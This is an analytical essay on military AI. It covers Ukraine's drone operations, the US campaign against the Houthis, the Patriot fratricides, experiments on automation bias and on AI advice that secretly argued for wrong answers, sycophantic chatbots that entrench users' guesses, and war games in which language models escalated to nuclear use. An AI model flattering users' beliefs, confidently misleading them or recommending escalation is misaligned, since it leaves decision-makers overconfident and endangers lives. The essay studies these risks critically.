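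CSIS's *How Ukraine's Operation "Spider's Web" Redefines Asymmetric Warfare* estimates that each drone cost between $600 and $1,000. By that estimate, the 117 drones Ukraine launched cost at most $117,000, not counting the trucks, the agents or 18 months of planning. Pilots outside Russia controlled them through Russia's mobile phone networks. ArduPilot, a free autopilot popular with hobbyists, kept the drones steady when commands arrived late. Russian air defenses failed to stop small, low-flying drones that took off just outside the air bases.

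AI's role in the attack is less certain. TWZ's *Confirmed Losses Of Russian Aircraft Mount After Ukrainian Drone Assault* (2025) quotes the SBU as saying that some drones lost their signal and used AI to continue along a planned route. CSIS thinks AI probably also helped pilots aim at fuel tanks and other weak points, after it was trained on retired Soviet bombers in a Ukrainian museum. CEPA, another Washington research institute, found no direct evidence that AI guided the final approach and attributes the success to planning, creativity and deception.

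The damage figures varied as widely as those for Kosovo. In *SSU releases unique footage of special operation ‘Spider Web’*, the Security Service of Ukraine (SBU) claimed to have hit 41 aircraft and destroyed most of them. American officials told Reuters that Ukraine had hit up to 20 and destroyed about ten, according to the Kyiv Independent. Satellite images that TWZ examined showed ten or eleven destroyed bombers, and the Arms Control Association's *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks* put the number at eleven. Two radar planes in the SBU's video may already have been out of service, since at least one was missing some of its engines. Some people studying the pictures mistook the tires that Russia lays on its bombers for scorch marks.

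Eleven bombers is still a serious loss, because Russia no longer makes either type that Ukraine destroyed. But the attack depended on surprise and would be hard to repeat. Janes' *Operation Spiderweb* (2025) reports that the drones meant for a fifth base, Ukrainka, blew up on the way there. Russia did not change its position in peace talks that week.

### Cheap AI for weaker forces

In Ukraine, the smaller army has used cheap AI to make up for its shortage of soldiers, although arguments about AI and low-technology adversaries often assume that the less advanced side will not adopt new technology. Each Zvook listening station costs around $500. The system covers about 20,000 square kilometers and lets Ukraine leave many radars switched off until a station detects something, so that Russia cannot find and attack them by their emissions. Another program combines reports from civilians who see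 a drone or missile and press a button on their phones. It had about 200,000 active users and could put a sighting on the air defenders' map within seven seconds. Ukraine's army designed its software to use information from civilians, whereas the armies in Lyall and Wilson's study learned little from them.

Russia is not a low-technology power, but sanctions have cut it off from many advanced components. *Constraint Breeds Lethality* (Ruzic, 2026) describes how Russia built the Lancet, an attack drone costing $30,000 to $35,000, with smuggled Western parts, including Nvidia computers for target recognition. Trackers counted about 2,800 Lancet strikes through mid-2024. Russia claimed that 77.7 percent hit their targets, which outsiders cannot easily check. Ruzic argues that shortages pushed Russia toward cheap weapons that it could improve quickly, while Western procurement favored expensive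 ones that take years to approve. But Ruzic acknowledges that interrupted supplies lower the Lancet's quality. In 2026, debris from a Lancet fell in central Kyiv. TSN's *How AI-guided Lancet drone reached central Kyiv* quotes an expert who says such drones can find targets from stored images without outside control, which makes them hard to jam.

Each side also learns from the weapons it captures. Russian specialists studied Ukraine's Bumblebee, an AI-guided drone funded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and praised its components. CSIS reports that an enemy can copy a drone's hardware within weeks but needs much longer to copy encrypted software. Encryption protects only part of the technology, though, because ArduPilot is free to anyone and ZIR's makers trained their target-recognition model on publicly available data.

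Militias could obtain these tools too. In its account of the bomber strike, CSIS warns that cheap drones and open-source AI will appeal to non-state groups, though it gives no example of one already using AI this way. A militia could buy the parts more easily than it could match Ukraine's engineers, labeled footage or years of daily practice. If a militia builds even a crude version, an army with better AI will have to hide from the militia's detectors as well as search for its fighters.

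### The campaign against the Houthis

The Houthis, an Iranian-backed movement that controls much of northern Yemen, began attacking ships in the Red Sea in November 2023, saying they were supporting the Palestinians in Gaza. Traffic there soon fell by more than half. American warships could shoot down many of the drones and missiles, but often used interceptors costing $1 million to $2 million against weapons worth $10,000 to $20,000.

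On March 15, 2025, the United States began Operation Rough Rider, a bombing campaign against the Houthis. US Central Command said the campaign aimed to restore freedom of navigation and American deterrence. The United States committed six B-2 stealth bombers and two aircraft carriers, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Has Struck Over 1,000 Houthi Targets in Renewed Campaign*. In 52 days, American forces carried out more than 1,100 strikes and killed hundreds of fighters, including several senior commanders. They also bombed a migrant detention center. The monitoring group Airwars estimated that the campaign killed 224 civilians, according to Wikipedia's *March–May 2025 United States attacks in Yemen*. Some estimates put the total cost near $2 billion, or about $1.8 million per strike.

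The Houthis mostly relied on cheap weapons and on hiding, but they also had air defenses that could reach American drones. Associated Press' *Yemen’s Houthis down Reaper drones worth US$200 million as Pentagon losses mount* reports that they shot down seven Reapers in less than six weeks. Reapers are large, slow surveillance and attack drones that cost about $30 million each. ABC News (2025) called their video key to finding targets for the air strikes, so the Houthis were destroying some of the sensors the campaign relied on. The Houthis also nearly hit an F-16 and an F-35 fighter, according to a New York Times report relayed by The New Arab.

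The bombing continued at a high rate into late April despite the losses. By then, Janes reported, CENTCOM said that Houthi ballistic missile launches had fallen by 69 percent and one-way drone attacks by 55 percent. The strikes may have destroyed that much of the Houthis' ability to attack, but crews may also have been saving their missiles, as with Iraq's Scuds. American intelligence agencies reportedly found only some degradation and judged that the Houthis could easily rebuild.

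President Trump announced on May 6 that the United States and the Houthis had reached a ceasefire. *President Trump announces ceasefire between US and Houthis* (FDD's Long War Journal, 2025) quotes a statement from Oman, the mediator, that neither side would target the other, "including American vessels." The Houthis' chief negotiator said the deal did not cover Israel, and he did not rule out attacks on Israel-linked ships, according to Baird Maritime's *Depleted but still potent*. The United States had therefore secured protection for its own ships but not for shipping in general.

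AI's contribution is hard to judge because Central Command, which already had Maven, deliberately released few details of how it planned the strikes. Even a much better list of targets would probably not have secured the Red Sea for everyone, because the Houthis could keep launching as long as they held northern Yemen. Driving them out would have required ground troops, and the United States sent none and found no united Yemeni force to support. Two weeks after the ceasefire, the Houthis declared a blockade of the Israeli port of Haifa. They kept firing at Israel and attacking commercial ships until late September.

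## Evidence on whether soldiers trust machines too much, 2003 to 2026

Armies rarely publish evidence of how much their soldiers trust machines. One of the fullest records concerns the Patriot, an American air defense system that shot down two allied aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The Patriot's computer tracks objects on radar and labels them. The system needs an operator's approval to fire in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

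### The Patriot shootdowns

Late on March 22, 2003, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a symbol on a Patriot crew's screen showed an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. The battery sent a signal asking the object to identify itself as friendly and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide. They fired, and their missile killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

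The Patriot computer's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were broad enough to cover missiles from around the world, and a Tornado descending to land fit them. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault that its crew did not know about. The Patriot battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery's crew could reach headquarters only through a neighboring battery and knew little about the traffic around them. The Army had also trained Patriot crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. The British inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. US Central Command found that the crew had followed the rules and fired in "perceived self-defense," according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

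John Hawley, a psychologist at the Army's research laboratory, later studied both shootdowns. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) recounts how commanders tried to prevent another accident by keeping the launchers on standby, so that the system could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone made a launcher ready. Soon afterward, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare. The batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. Its interceptor searched for the nonexistent missile, found a US Navy F-18 and destroyed it, killing the pilot.

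The Defense Science Board (2005) blamed three weaknesses. The equipment for telling friend from foe worked very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Air defense units shared so little information that a battery could be "very much alone." And the Patriot was largely automatic, with operators trained to trust its software. The board recommended giving operators more control, but it called the Patriot's missile defense a substantial success because the batteries had engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they protected and almost certainly stopped at least eight.

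The board thought the automatic design would suit a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq there were about 41,000 allied flights and only nine such missiles. Two wrongful shootdowns in 41,000 flights is an error rate of about one in 20,000. Yet Hawley counts only 11 Patriot engagements, so about 18 percent of them hit friendly aircraft. A launcher detector has the same problem when farm trucks far outnumber launchers. Operators may know that a system is almost never wrong about the aircraft it tracks and still trust its alarms far too much.

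These cases support the overconfidence claim, but they are little help in understanding individual soldiers' psychology, because the Army had taught its crews to trust the machine. Experiments can better separate people's own tendency to trust machines from the effects of training, because researchers can give people advice without ordering them to take it.

### Friend or foe in ten seconds

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on a simple version of the Patriot crew's task. They learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by shape and practiced five times. They then judged ten partly hidden aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. After most judgments, they received a recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice came from an AI or a human analyst, whether it was right,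 and whether the adviser was described as extensively tested or still in testing.

People changed their answers after 23 percent of the recommendations. When the adviser was an AI, the estimated rate was 20 percent among those with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 percent among those with a moderate amount, and 16 percent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn argue that people who know a little about the technology are overconfident in it, while those who know more have learned its limits. Participants' confidence in their own ability also mattered. Those who got every practice aircraft wrong switched more than 25 percent of the time on AI advice, while those with a perfect score switched 18 percent of the time. Describing the AI as extensively tested raised the rate by less than two percentage points.

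These rates include people who switched from a wrong answer to a right one, so they measure reliance on the adviser more than automation bias. Only 25 participants answered both of the survey's knowledge questions about AI correctly, which makes the drop at the expert end uncertain.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, ran the same test in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. This time they separated good reliance from bad, using only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's advice against a picture guide:

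| Easier rounds with AI advice | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice (automation bias) | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Did not switch when the AI was right (algorithm aversion) | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The percentages in the top row are low partly because they include rounds in which the AI was right and could not mislead anyone. Counting only rounds with wrong advice and adjusting for differences between the groups, Kahn and colleagues estimated that cadets followed the advice 8.3 percent of the time and the public 18.2 percent. By either measure, the cadets made this error about half as often as the public.

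The cadets also paid more attention than the public to how thoroughly the adviser had been tested. They changed their answers 8.5 percent of the time when it was extensively tested and 4.6 percent when it was still in testing. The public's rates were nearly the same, at 11.7 and 11.4 percent. These results are good evidence against the idea that military training makes young officers defer to machines.

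The reason the cadets did better is less clear. West Point teaches all its cadets about AI, and they scored much higher than the public on knowledge of it. But in the adjusted comparison, a person's background in AI did not predict whether they followed wrong advice. Other military training may have helped, or West Point may select careful people. The cadets also took the test three years after the public did, and fewer than half of those invited completed it.

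The figures for algorithm aversion probably overstate distrust. The cadets' percentages come from 516 rounds, about the number of easier rounds in which they received any AI advice. The count therefore seems to include rounds in which a cadet had answered correctly, the AI agreed, and the cadet had no reason to switch. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate distrust of the AI from a person's confidence in their first answer.

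### Why one remedy will not fix both

Kahn and colleagues concluded that automation bias and algorithm aversion may need different remedies, because the cadets showed less of the bias but no less of the aversion. Their measure of aversion is too weak to prove this, but simple arithmetic supports it. If a system makes 100 recommendations and 90 are right, officers who accept them all make ten mistakes. If their commander tells them to be more skeptical and they reject 30 at random, they will on average reject 27 good recommendations and still accept seven bad ones, for a total of 34 mistakes.

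To reduce automation bias, officers need a way to identify bad recommendations, such as a second source and enough time to consult it. Kahn and colleagues review research that supports designs that make users verify the output themselves. Complicated machine explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. Reliability can also make the problem worse, because people stop checking a system that is consistently accurate.

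Algorithm aversion calls for evidence that the system works, such as test results from similar conditions or long practice with it. Kahn and colleagues cite the *Vincennes*, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the plane as civilian and the crew overrode it under stress, so a warning against trusting computers would not have helped.

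The military's response to the Patriot accidents shows how a broad restriction on an automated weapon can weaken a defense. After the loss of the F-18, the Air Force barred Patriot batteries from firing without its permission, even in self-defense. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a battery to request permission. Hawley wrote that the decision in effect took the Patriot "out of the fight," and that luckily Iraq fired no more missiles. He also warned that a mass attack could overwhelm operators who supervise an automated defense too closely.

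Hawley preferred to train crews on difficult cases, so that they learn from experience when to trust the system and when to question it. The Army began teaching trainees how to question the Patriot's labels. Such training could reduce both excessive trust and excessive doubt, but it takes much longer than issuing a warning.

### Accepting an answer and becoming surer of it

Maven's users now also work with language models, which give answers and reasons in fluent prose. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested how readily people accept such answers. In three experiments, 1,372 participants worked on short puzzles that each had an obvious but wrong answer. Most could consult ChatGPT, which the researchers had secretly instructed to answer some puzzles correctly and to argue confidently for the wrong answer on others.

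In the first experiment, with 359 people, those who had the assistant consulted it on about half the puzzles. When it was wrong, they adopted its answer 79.8 percent of the time. People without the assistant solved 45.8 percent of the puzzles. Those with it solved 71.0 percent when it was set to give right answers and 31.5 percent when it was set to give wrong ones. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender," which means adopting the machine's answer with little scrutiny instead of using it to help form a judgment.

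Access to the assistant also raised people's confidence in their answers from 65.3 to 77.0 percent, and confidence did not clearly fall among those who had received more wrong answers from it. Only part of this increase of almost 12 points was justified. If the assistant was right half the time, its users solved about 51 percent of the puzzles, five points more than people working alone.

In March 2026, the news site Defense One covered the work in *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots*, which says that people relied on the AI even when they knew it was wrong. The experiments recorded whether people adopted wrong answers, not whether they knew the answers were wrong.

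A related danger is that intelligence staffs may stop reporting uncertainty, even though "I don't know" is often the right answer for an analyst looking at a blurred shape beside a farm building. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found this effect even when the advice was wrong and people had a financial reason to be accurate.

Language models can also mislead without saying anything false, because they tend to agree with the user. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, explain how this happens using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief after seeing evidence:

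p(h | d) ∝ p(d | h) × p(h)

Here p(h) is the initial belief in a hypothesis h, p(d | h) is the chance of seeing the evidence d if h is true, and p(h | d) is the revised belief. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to."

Suppose a commander thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the enemy hides launchers only in orchards. Otherwise, the launchers could be in any hiding place, and a tenth of those are orchards. If a random search turns up a launcher in an orchard, the commander should become 91 percent sure of the orchard theory, since 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.91. But if the software picked that launcher from its files because the commander had asked about orchards, it would have found one whichever theory was true. The example is then no evidence for the orchard theory, but a commander who does not know how the software chose it will still become 91 percent sure.

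Batista and Griffiths show that people who reason perfectly by this rule will each grow surer of an early guess with such a chatbot but, on average, get no closer to the truth. They tested the prediction on 557 people, who tried to find the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6. The rule was that all three numbers must be even, but many people guess something narrower, such as numbers that rise by two. In each of three rounds, participants stated their guess and their confidence, and a chatbot then gave them another sequence that fit the true rule.

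| How the chatbot chose its sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Default behavior of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| Told to confirm the user's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Told to contradict the user's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| At random | 29.5% | −56.8 |

An ordinary chatbot therefore behaved much like one instructed to confirm the user's guess. Batista and Griffiths also tried a chatbot that praised users enthusiastically, and 11.8 percent of them found the rule. Removing the compliments from a military chatbot would probably not be enough, because most of the harm seems to come from its choice of examples. American analysts made a similar mistake in 1971 when they judged the traffic through Laos from sensors on the roads they already knew about.

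*Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) argues that chatbots cause some of this harm by speaking with a single voice, so users don't have to compare views. If that is right, a planning tool that also had to argue against the commander's theory might help. In the number game, though, a chatbot that always contradicted the user did only half as well as one that chose at random.

### From a short test to a command post

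Batista and Griffiths used a number puzzle, which is very different from the work of a targeting cell. They paid participants $1.10 for a task that usually took about five minutes, and wrong guesses carried no penalty. Officers have stronger reasons to be careful. Shaw and Nave found that paying people for correct answers and giving them immediate feedback reduced their tendency to accept wrong advice but did not eliminate it. Staffs in war may have the incentive to be right but not the feedback, because they often cannot tell whether a strike hit a launcher or a decoy.

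In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, 485 people either had 30 seconds per puzzle or could take as long as they liked. Those who consulted the assistant followed its wrong advice about equally often in both groups, 72.3 percent of the time with the limit and 74.6 percent without it. The limit cut the accuracy of people who worked mostly without the assistant from 51.5 to 34.0 percent. Under the same limit, frequent users of the assistant solved 71.3 percent of puzzles when it was right, but only 12.1 percent when it was wrong. A rushed staff may therefore gain a great deal from good software, but has little protection when the software is wrong.

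Other differences suggest that the experiments underestimate the risk. Their advisers were wrong about half the time, but a system in military use should be right far more often, and people check a reliable system less. The cadets worked for about 12 minutes, whereas Patriot crews watched their screens for long, uneventful shifts, which the general who commissioned Hawley's study described as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." The West Point study also could not measure errors of omission, which matter most against an enemy who hides, because in these errors people fail to act when the machine raises no alarm.

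The task limits what the cadets' results can show. The comparison of errors left out the harder rounds, in which nobody could check the advice because a key feature of the aircraft was hidden. Intelligence work often resembles those rounds, especially when a staff is judging what an enemy intends. The cadets also worked alone, while officers on a staff can correct each other or defer to a superior. Kahn and colleagues recommend repeating the test with sergeants and officers later in their careers. For now, the evidence supports only the conclusion that future officers can resist bad advice when they have the means to check it.

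### When headquarters demands speed

Kahn and colleagues add that an army could rely too heavily on AI even if none of its operators were biased. If standing orders tell soldiers to trust a system more than its accuracy justifies, the fault lies with the commanders who wrote the orders. The Tornado's loss fits this description, since the Patriot crew did what their training and rules required.

A demand for speed can have the same effect without any order to trust the machine. Suppose a proper check of one target takes ten minutes. Six analysts working eight hours each can check 288 targets a day. If headquarters wants 1,000 a day, each target gets less than three minutes. Even analysts with perfect judgment would have to miss the quota or skip proper checks.

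Officials often promise that AI will make decisions both faster and better. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, quotes Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defense secretary, making both claims. Both can be true, but a staff has to divide the time it saves between speed and quality. If software cuts an hour's work to ten minutes, the staff can spend the other 50 minutes checking the result or finding five more targets. Commanders make that choice, and in war they tend to choose more targets. A former senior military official who had worked on deploying AI in combat told Defense One that after about two weeks of fighting the question becomes "how fast can you generate targets?" Defense One found little evidence that the Pentagon was monitoring how the tools affected their users.

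Israel's use of Lavender may be an example. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that officers reviewed each name in seconds were probably wrong, and point instead to the level of certainty that commanders accepted. In either case, better-calibrated analysts alone could not have solved the problem.

Investigators can easily mistake an organization's failure for an individual's. After the F-18 was shot down, an Army board recommended a formal reprimand for the officer who had ordered the launchers to ready, because the officer had not stopped the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Army had become complacent about the Patriot, staffed it with less experienced crews and cut their training. It then drilled them in set procedures instead of teaching them to think through unusual cases.

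Hawley had warned about the automatic mode in a 1992 paper. After the shootdowns, a technical specialist on the investigating team read it and told him it "predicted everything that happened to Patriot." By 2017 the Army had added some oversight and new training scenarios, but it still moved operators to other jobs before they became fully proficient.

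## Whether AI advice makes escalation more likely, 2020 to 2026

In 2003, Patriot crews killed three allied airmen by mistake. Their errors did not widen the war, but a similar error during a crisis between two nuclear powers could escalate it. AI might make escalation more likely in three ways. A model may recommend force where a human adviser would recommend patience. Software may speed up operations so much that diplomats have no time to work. And an army that cannot fight without its network may strike first because it fears losing it.

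Most of the experiments test whether models favor force, usually by having language models play war games.

### Language models in charge of countries

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues put language models in charge of eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. Each day, every country could send messages and take up to three actions from a list of 27, which ranged from trade talks to a full nuclear attack. All eight countries in a game used the same model. The researchers tested five models in three opening situations: a neutral one, an invasion and a cyberattack. They ran each combination ten times, for 150 games in total.

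All the models tended to build up their armed forces, and none moved significantly toward de-escalation over the 14 days. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons. Nuclear attacks made up 0.1 to 0.2 percent of actions for GPT-3.5 and Meta's Llama 2, and about 7 percent for GPT-4-Base. Few armies would knowingly use GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the later training that makes a chatbot follow instructions and avoid harm. Its stated reason for one nuclear attack ended with "We have it! Let's use it." On another turn, its reasoning was the opening text of *Star Wars*, which suggests that it was continuing a familiar passage more than weighing a decision.

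In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers that loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. The models played 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. It had 30 options, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centers.

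In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side reached or passed the level of limited nuclear use. This count may overstate actual use, because two of the options above that level are threats. No model chose any of the eight options that conceded something. When one side made a nuclear threat or attack, the other de-escalated 25 percent of the time. Three games reached all-out nuclear war. Gemini chose it in one of them. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser nuclear step, and a random accident raised it to the maximum. Payne included such accidents to represent miscommunication or technical failure.

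Models look much more restrained when researchers ask them single questions. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight American and Chinese models on multiple-choice questions about nuclear policy, half of them about crises, and collected about 380,000 answers. On the crisis questions, the models chose a nuclear threat in 8 to 22 percent of answers, depending on the model, but chose nuclear use in less than 2 percent.

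Both studies included GPT-5.2, so differences between models cannot fully explain the gap. Longer games give a model more chances to use a weapon, but this explains only part of the gap. If a model had a 2 percent chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn, it would use them in about 20 percent of 11-turn games. Payne's games with a deadline lasted about 11 turns on average, and GPT-5.2 reached the level of nuclear use in all eight of the deadline games it played.

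### How rules and wording change the results

Payne's rules rewarded escalation. On each turn, the side that had escalated further gained territory in proportion to the difference, and a large enough lead won the game. A side that conceded therefore lost ground unless its opponent conceded at least as much. The scoring did not count civilian deaths. A model that never concedes may simply be playing well under these rules.

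The briefings also encouraged the use of force. One warned of an imminent enemy attack and stated that success "requires decisive nuclear action." The instructions described one country's leader as unpredictable and dramatic, so Gemini was partly repeating them when it wrote about using unpredictability as a weapon. Payne replies that each model kept its own style whichever country it played.

GPT-5.2 changed most when a game had a deadline. On Payne's scale, which was hidden from the models, all-out nuclear war scored 1,000. GPT-5.2's typical peak was 175 in games without a deadline, about the level of moving nuclear weapons forward, and 900 in games with one. It lost all four of its open-ended games against other models and won six of the eight with a deadline. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, which makes the two effects hard to separate. The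 best evidence that the deadline itself mattered comes from a contest over mineral deposits, where GPT-5.2 reached nuclear use in both of its games even though the briefing mentioned no threat to the country's survival.

Rivera and colleagues' neutral opening was not entirely neutral, because some of the countries had instructions to overturn the existing order. The researchers tested eight versions of the prompt on three models. No version significantly changed a model's average escalation score, but removing the countries' goals did reduce GPT-3.5's share of violent and nuclear actions. With ten games per version, the test could detect only large effects. The counts of violent actions are a better guide than the score, which subtracts two points for a peaceful action but adds four for posturing.

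Jensen and colleagues found that the models' advice depended more on which country they were advising than on added warnings. The models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. Some of this difference may reflect the countries' real doctrines. The researchers also added sentences to the question that described a threat to the state's survival and raised a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. These sentences raised the rate by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about four points each for GPT-5.2 and GLM, another Chinese model. The other five models showed no significant change.

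Jensen and colleagues asked the models every question five times with the options in random order, and all five answers matched for only 43 percent of the crisis prompts. For 24 percent, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A staff that consults such a model once therefore cannot know whether it has received the model's usual advice. Jensen and colleagues also cite a study by Touchent in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English.

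### Human experts in the same crisis

To judge whether a model is too aggressive, researchers need to know what people would do in its place. Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, had 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, play a fictional crisis near Taiwan. They then had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulate teams in the same game 80 times per set-up. In the first of two moves, the teams advised the president on how an American carrier group should use a new AI weapon when facing a crowd of small Chinese militia vessels. Before the second move, the weapon misfired and caused Chinese casualties, and the teams planned a response to China's reaction.

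The game offered 21 possible actions. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of them about as often as the experts did, GPT-4 matched the experts on ten and GPT-4o on nine. All three models were more cautious in that they more often told the ships to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to use the AI weapon for automated targeting. Human teams that de-escalated in the first move still chose aggressive actions in the second 65 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for GPT-4 and 86 percent for GPT-4o. Lamparth and colleagues concluded that the models can be more aggressive than the experts, depending on the model and the set-up. Payne's summary of the study, that the models were significantly more aggressive, is therefore too strong.

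Adding the president's priorities to the briefing made GPT-3.5 more likely to fire on Chinese vessels, even though avoiding escalation was one of them, after protecting American service members and limiting damage to the carrier group. Longer simulated discussions among the team members made the models more aggressive, which brought GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 closer to the human experts. The simulated players hardly ever disagreed, a pattern Lamparth and colleagues call "farcical harmony." Describing all of them as strict pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change their choices. An officer who asks such software to simulate a debate among advisers will get little real dissent.

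### From a simulated leader to a real staff

In the games that Rivera and colleagues and Payne ran, the models made the decisions. In the Taiwan game and in the questions from Jensen and colleagues, the models only gave recommendations, but there was no human leader to weigh them. In a headquarters, a model's answer would be one recommendation among several, and officers could reject it. None of the studies tested whether a model's advice changes what commanders do. A proper test would give the advice to randomly chosen teams and withhold it from the rest. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes crisis games from 2023 with a similar design, in which some players knew more than others about a rival's use of AI. The players all had at least ten years' experience in national security.

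Even games with human players have limits. Heath (2023), in *Wargames Can't Tell Us How to Deter a Chinese Attack on Taiwan*, warns against studying deterrence or escalation control with games built to simulate combat, because military and political questions need very different information. Language models add further problems. Jensen and colleagues expect an army's version might behave differently from the basic models they tested, because it would have its own instructions, documents and tools. Developers also replace models within months.

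Not all of these differences make the real risk smaller. Suppose a model recommends a nuclear threat in 20 percent of its answers to a question. An officer who asks five times has a 67 percent chance of seeing that recommendation at least once (1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.67). A commander who already favors force could keep asking until the software recommends it, or pick the most forceful of ten plans generated in a few seconds. The number-puzzle experiments on agreeable chatbots suggest that the commander would then be more confident in the decision.

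James Johnson, then at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, argued that decision support would be "fundamentally destabilizing" because it replaces human empathy, intuition and critical thinking. The games partly support this view, since the models' output treated nuclear strikes as ordinary tools of policy. But Johnson assumes that the software replaces human judgment instead of informing it, and that human judgment would be calmer. On the *Vincennes*, according to Kahn and colleagues, the crew made the wrong judgment even though the computer was correct.

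### Speed and time for diplomacy

RAND's 2020 report *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* drew partly on a war game in which people commanded forces with AI and autonomous systems. The players set their systems to different levels of autonomy to show resolve, and the speed of those systems led to inadvertent escalation. The report concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding opponents' signals, especially those meant to calm a crisis. If a ship turns away to offer a truce, tracking software may record only a change of course.

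RAND described the report as exploratory, and a single game cannot show how often speed would cause escalation. The systems in the game could act by themselves, so the finding applies most directly to weapons like the Patriot in automatic mode and less directly to decision support, which leaves the decision to a human.

Payne's deadlines tested the effect of imminent defeat rather than hurried thinking. A model had as much time to think on the last turn as on the first, but a side behind on territory near the deadline was about to lose for good, so it had little to lose by gambling. A leader could face that choice in a slow war as well as a fast one. Shaw and Nave's puzzles are better evidence on hurried decisions. When people had a time limit and their assistant was wrong, they rarely found the right answer.

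Faster planning software can leave more time for diplomacy in a crisis. If a military staff needs three days to plan a strike, its government must start planning three days before a deadline, and the other side may notice the preparations and react. If the staff can plan the strike in an hour, the government can use those three days to negotiate. The danger arises when leaders act quickly because they can, or because they fear the enemy will.

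### When striking first pays

Fear of losing its networks can lead a state to start a war, even without AI advice to do so or pressure to decide quickly. In her CNAS paper, Schneider argued that a weaker state may attack the networks its enemy depends on because it could not survive a war in which they worked. The stronger state knows this and may attack first to protect its networks.

A simple calculation shows how dependence changes the incentive. Let P be the value a state places on peace, F the value of striking first and S the value of being struck first. Peace is the best of the three. Being struck first is usually the worst, though a weak enemy's strike may cost less than starting a war. Let q be the probability that the enemy will strike if the state waits. Waiting is then worth, on average,

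(1 − q) × P + q × S

Striking first is worth F. It pays when F is greater than the value of waiting, which is true when

q > (P − F) / (P − S)

The right-hand side is a threshold. A state that thinks an enemy strike is more likely than this does better, by its own reckoning, to attack. The numbers below are only illustrative and set P at 0:

| Situation | F | S | Threshold for striking first |
|---|---|---|---|
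| The force can fight on after losing its network | −20 | −30 | 2/3 |
| The force is nearly helpless without its network | −20 | −60 | 1/3 |
| The same force, with a more effective first strike | −15 | −60 | 1/4 |
| The enemy can do little damage | −20 | −10 | None: striking first never pays |

Dependence halves the threshold in this example, from 2/3 to 1/3, even though the enemy is no more hostile. If the same technology also makes a first strike more effective, the threshold falls further. The enemy can do the same calculation, and once it sees that the other side has more reason to attack, it has more reason to attack first. This raises q for both sides.

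AI can also make an opponent feel exposed. Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018) reported that experts convened by RAND worried that better analysis of sensor data could convince countries that an enemy could find their nuclear weapons. The RAND paper on that work added that a capability can have this effect even if it does not exist, as long as the other side believes it does. Exaggerated claims about what AI can find could therefore make an opponent more likely to escalate.

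The formula leaves out much of what leaders can do in a crisis, such as dispersing their forces, switching to backup systems or negotiating. Leaders also rarely know q even roughly. The formula is still useful for comparing remedies. Backup radios and crews trained to work without the network raise S, which makes a force better able to fight a war and also less likely to start one.

### Weak enemies and longer target lists

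Most low-technology adversaries cannot disable an army's sensors, so the fear of a first strike explains little about wars against them. In the last row of the table, the stronger side loses more by attacking than by being attacked, so striking first would not be justified even if an attack were certain. A regional power with long-range missiles, such as Iran, falls between a militia and a great power.

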